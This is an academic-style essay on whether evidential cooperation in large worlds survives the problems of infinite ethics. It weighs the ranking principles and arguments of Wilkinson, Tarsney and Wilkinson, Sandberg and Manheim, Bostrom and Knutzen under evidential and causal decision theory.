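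Wilkinson's principle of Additivity ranks one world at least as high as another with the same locations if the differences in value between them, added in any order, have a total that is zero or more or that grows without limit. Nearly every proposal for ranking infinite worlds satisfies this principle. If every copy of an agent saves nine more lives, the total grows without limit in any order, so nearly every proposal supports taking only box B. But the agent who cares about welfare faces infinitely many losses of 1 and infinitely many gains of 10, whose total depends on the order, so Additivity does not rank cooperation against defection for her. This contrast is an inference from the principle, and neither Wilkinson nor MacAskill and colleagues draw it.

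The compromise utility function seems to solve the problem only for an agent who has already adopted it. If it gives welfare and art equal weight, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit of what she values to produce 10 units of what others value, then every act of cooperation adds 9 where it happens. The total grows without limit, whatever order the acts are counted in. But the agent adopted the compromise because she could expect it to serve her own values, and to check this she has to go back to the losses of 1 and gains of 10 in what she values.

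Expected Catching Up lets her do so. Suppose a region *Rₘ* contains *Sₘ* agents who share her values and *Oₘ* who hold the others. Suppose also that her cooperating raises the probability of cooperation by *s* for each agent in the first group and by *o* for each in the second. By her own values, the expected change in that region is

10 × *o* × *Oₘ* − *s* × *Sₘ*.

If the two groups are equally common and equally correlated with her, the expected change is positive and grows with the region, so she should cooperate. The wager also applies, because CDT counts only her own sacrifice against cooperation, and that stays the same however large the region is. But if the groups are equally common and *s* is twenty times *o*, the expected change is negative and falls without limit as the region grows. EDT and CDT then both recommend defecting, so uncertainty between them gives her no reason to cooperate.

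Expected Catching Up lets us do the calculation again and say how common each value system is, but the result still depends on the correlations between agents. DiGiovanni's worry that agents correlate more with those who share their values is therefore just as serious in an infinite universe as in a finite one.

Expected Catching Up may also leave out many of the agents ECL is meant to include. Oesterheld's multiverse can consist of separate universes, and a region that grows outwards from one agent never reaches a universe with no spatial connection to hers. Carlsmith similarly notes that rules of this kind can't rank worlds whose locations can't be matched up in a natural way. An agent who relies on Expected Catching Up can count on cooperators in her own universe, if it is infinite, but needs a further principle to include anyone beyond it.

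## Is this a special problem for ECL, or a problem for everyone?

The previous section's rules for comparing infinite worlds all have serious drawbacks. Defenders of ECL can reply that this is no reason to reject ECL in particular, because anyone whose ethics covers infinite worlds has to choose among the same rules. The reply draws on Carlsmith, who calls infinities "everyone's problem" in his summary of *On infinite ethics*.

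### Proofs that affect every theory

The reply relies on proofs that certain attractive principles cannot all be true. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe four such proofs. One shows that a weak form of Pareto conflicts with a principle of anonymity. Weak Pareto is the principle that a world is better than another with the same people if every one of them is better off in it. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds with the same people are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose there is exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and everybody gains 1 unit. Weak Pareto implies that the world has improved. But there is still exactly one person at every level, so anonymity implies that the world is just as good as before.

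Another proof uses a much weaker anonymity principle, that a world stays equally good if finitely many people swap welfare levels. Any ranking that satisfies this principle and weak Pareto either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or cannot be written down in full. Bostrom's hyperreal method ranks every pair only by using an ultrafilter, and Tarsney and Wilkinson can't see what would make one ultrafilter the right one.

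None of this involves correlated agents, and giving up total utilitarianism doesn't help much. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that average utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worst off face similarly great difficulties. Bostrom points out that many opponents of utilitarianism are affected too. They may care about rights and special obligations, but they usually also think it matters how much an act adds to total well-being. If no act can change the total, that part of their view gives no reason to choose one act over another.

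So the theoretical problem isn't special to ECL, but a theory may struggle to rank two worlds that nobody ever has to choose between. In the example about anonymity, infinitely many people gain something, and as far as we know, no single person can bring that about. Whether the problem is as serious in practice for everyone as for ECL depends on how much of the universe a person's choice affects.

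### A finite reach

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that infinities do not matter for decisions. Nothing travels faster than light, so a person can affect only a limited part of the universe, even if the whole is infinite. That part contains a finite amount of matter, which can be arranged in only finitely many ways. Beings made of this matter can store only a finite amount of information about what they value. For the space humanity could reach in the next 100,000 years, Sandberg and Manheim put the limit at about 10¹³⁴ bits. They conclude that the difference in value between any two options is finite, however much value there is elsewhere.

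This argument assumes that current physics is broadly correct. Sandberg and Manheim accept a small chance that current physics is wrong in a way that makes infinite value achievable, and that this chance would dominate any calculation of expected value. They answer that people often defend maximising expected value by pointing to risks that one can insure against or take many times, and that neither is possible with a single question about which laws of physics hold.

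Tarsney and Wilkinson offer similar protection without claiming that achievable value has a limit. Their principle, Sum of Differences, is close to Wilkinson's Additivity and likewise gives a ranking only if the order of addition doesn't matter. If the worlds being compared differ in only finitely many places, an agent can ignore the rest and reason as if the universe were finite. They know of only three proposals for ranking infinite worlds that reject the principle.

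They extend it to uncertain outcomes by letting an agent ignore any place where the chance of each level of value is the same whichever option she picks. This matters because an act's physical effects may continue forever. On some cosmological theories, random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains long after the last stars die, and a small movement today might alter which brains appear. But nobody can predict how, so an agent has no reason to expect one option to produce better brains than another.

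The protection is incomplete because our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. If so, an act that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes it more likely that infinitely many people will exist. Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore think the hard problems could arise for choices about the long-term future, though a choice about what to eat for breakfast probably doesn't raise them.

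### An infinite difference

Even everyday choices can raise the problems of infinite ethics under EDT. Wilkinson says in a note that the hard cases may not arise if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, but that they may still arise for someone who follows EDT. Tarsney and Wilkinson make the same point, noting that such a person's choice can change what she should expect in infinitely many places.

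Wilkinson's example of an easy case is a choice between saving one person and saving five others. Suppose infinitely many copies of the agent face the same choice, each with a different six people in danger. The table gives the difference that saving five instead of one makes to each person.

| | The six people near her | The six near the next copy | The six near each further copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
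| What she causes | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| What her choice is evidence of | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | Depends on the order |

If only the first row counts, the total is 4 in any order, and she should save the five. The second row has infinitely many losses and infinitely many gains, so the total depends on the order, as it did with the donors and their holidays. Sum of Differences therefore no longer implies that saving five is better than saving one.

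This is a problem for EDT in general. An agent who follows EDT can't avoid it by refusing to take part in ECL, because her refusal would also be evidence about infinitely many other agents. To give any guidance in an infinite universe, EDT needs a stronger rule than Sum of Differences, and one might hope that the same rule would also support ECL.

But a rule strong enough for the rescue may not be strong enough for ECL. One could, for instance, add up the effects of each agent's act first and then add the results across agents. In the rescue, every copy's act then counts for +4, and the total grows without limit whatever the order of the agents. But this doesn't help the agent from the previous section who cares only about welfare. Her losses come from some agents' acts and her gains from others', so the total still depends on the order. This comparison is an inference from the principles,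 but it suggests that ECL has a difficulty beyond the one it shares with all uses of EDT. Even the rule that handles the rescue is disputable, because nobody who accepts all of Askell's assumptions could adopt it.

Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a choice with the same structure as ECL. Infinitely many future people will live under one of two sets of norms. The first set gives half of them a welfare of 2 and the other half 6. The second gives the same two halves 3 and 4. Compared with the second set, the first leaves infinitely many people 1 unit worse off and infinitely many others 2 units better off. Tarsney and Wilkinson see no clearly correct ranking and think the options may be incomparable. An agent who follows CDT would face this problem only if her act could shape an infinite future, but in an infinite universe, an agent who follows ECL faces a similar one whenever she decides whether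 to cooperate.

We could try to avoid such problems by ignoring very improbable possibilities. This might work for someone who follows CDT, because the theories on which she can affect infinitely many people are speculative. It would not work for ECL, because an infinite universe isn't improbable. Bostrom considers it more likely than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, so a threshold that excluded infinite worlds would also exclude risks that we clearly ought to take seriously.

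Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that rejecting CDT is one way to resist their conclusion. They think it leads to infinite value only on some cosmologies, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. But a single infinite space is enough to create infinities for ECL. So if they are right, infinite ethics poses little problem for followers of CDT, but ECL still needs a solution to it.

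### Counting only what one causes

One of Bostrom's proposed solutions to infinitarian paralysis, the causal approach, would turn this contrast into a direct argument against ECL. Under this approach, an agent assesses only the changes she causes and ignores the value of the rest of the world. Bostrom imagines an endless line of people who are alternately happy and unhappy, where an agent can make one of the happy people 1 unit happier. The line's total value is undefined whatever she does, but the change she causes is worth +1, so she should make it.

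The approach would remove the benefits of ECL but not the losses. The generous agent in Oesterheld's example would give up 1 unit and gain nothing, because she doesn't cause what distant agents do.

Bostrom himself finds the approach unsatisfactory. It implies that people should do good even when this doesn't make the world better, which is awkward for a theory on which an act's rightness depends on how good it makes the world. It also doesn't remove the paralysis, because a reasonable person should give some probability to theories on which she can cause infinitely many changes, and on those theories the expected value of what she causes is again undefined.

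Bostrom objects to the response of counting only effects that travel no faster than light, because if faster influence turned out to be possible, its effects would surely matter too. Even with this limit, an act could have infinitely many effects in some cosmologies, such as one in which an infinite universe goes through endless cycles.

Proponents of ECL have a further reason to reject the causal approach. ECL is for agents who care about what happens in places they can't causally affect, and the approach requires them to disregard those places. They would need an independent reason to stop caring, and avoiding a problem in infinite ethics seems a weak one if the approach doesn't solve that problem.

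### One choice that stands for infinitely many

Correlation between agents can also make infinite ethics easier. Bostrom's "class action" idea is to assess an act as part of something larger. In one version, a person considers what would happen if everyone accepted the rule behind the act. In another, which is closer to ECL, she thinks of herself as the collection of all her copies throughout the universe, which Bostrom writes as "YOU".

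The cardinal sum doesn't help here either, so Bostrom suggests measuring what this larger agent achieves by value density, the average value per unit of volume. A single person can't change the value density of an infinite universe, because a finite effect averages out to zero over an infinite volume. But if every region of a certain size contains one copy of her, and each copy saves a drowning child, the density rises by the value of one life per region.

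On this measure, an agent who follows EDT has a reason to save the child, because her choice is evidence that the density is higher. An agent who follows CDT and cares only about density has no reason to save anybody, because her own actions cannot change it. Bostrom notes that she could still adopt class action as a moral principle without changing her decision theory.

Value density can also rank cooperation against defection. Suppose every region contains one agent who cares about welfare and one who cares about art. If they all cooperate, each region loses 1 unit of welfare and gains 10, so welfare density rises by 9 units per region. But like Catching Up, this method makes the result depend on where people live.

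Bostrom sees another advantage in class action. A theory that puts infinite values before all finite ones can become fanatical. Under such a theory, it might be right to destroy a million civilisations for a tiny increase in the chance that the universe contains infinite good. With class action, infinite values still take priority, but ordinary acts are connected to them. Saving a drowning child is fairly strong evidence that infinitely many similar people save children too. Its connection to, say, a future technology that could create infinitely many lives is far weaker, so the right choice would usually depend on the evidence about similar people. This advantage disappears if the theory also lets larger infinite values take priority over smaller ones.

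### When every history happens

Knutzen's *Every History* raises a different worry about what choices can achieve in an infinite universe. Such a universe plausibly contains every finite history that the laws of physics allow, where a history might be everything that happens in a region as large as the observable universe. Whenever a person chooses between options she could realistically take, some of her duplicates elsewhere (people exactly or very nearly like her) take each of them.

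Suppose someone called Ayumi needs help, and two thirds of the people in your position throughout the universe help their Ayumi. If you help, the Ayumi near you is better off. But histories with and without that help both happen whatever you do, and Knutzen argues that your choice doesn't change how common each kind is. The laws of physics, rather than your decision, explain the two-thirds ratio. In his terms, choices are "self-locating", meaning that they settle which kind of history you are in without changing the pattern of value across the universe.

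Knutzen still sees a point in helping. He concludes that ethics needs a local perspective, from which a person has reason to promote value "around here". He thinks the problem remains even if Tarsney and Wilkinson are right that an agent can ignore what she can't affect. Their principles may rank helping above not helping, but don't explain why someone who takes the point of view of the whole universe should care which history she is in.

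If no choice changes the proportions, cooperating can't increase the share of agents who cooperate. A local perspective wouldn't help ECL either, because an agent who cooperates gives up some of what she values nearby in the hope of getting more of it far away.

Knutzen doesn't discuss EDT, but a follower of EDT could answer that the agent's choice can matter by being evidence about the proportions, even if it doesn't alter them. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that one third of her duplicates help and that two thirds do, and she has no reason to think herself unusual. If she helps, the two-thirds hypothesis becomes twice as likely as the other, so she should expect 5/9 of them to help. If she doesn't, she should expect 4/9. The proportion she should expect is therefore 1/9 higher if she helps, even though helping doesn't cause any duplicate to do anything.

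This answer doesn't require the proportion to be left open by the laws of physics. Arithmetic already determines what 507 divided by 13 is, but a child who works it out still learns what other children will get. Already knowing the proportion would undermine the answer, just as the postal worker's prediction undermines the argument for choosing C in the donation game.

The answer also depends on a rule, such as value density, that ranks a higher proportion of helpers as better, because by a simple count there are infinitely many helpers either way. Evidence about an agent's duplicates is not enough for ECL, because they largely share the agent's values, while the gains from ECL are supposed to come from agents who don't.

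DiGiovanni's doubt about how strongly we correlate with those other agents is a separate objection. It would weaken the case for ECL in a finite universe as well, so a solution to infinite ethics would not answer it.
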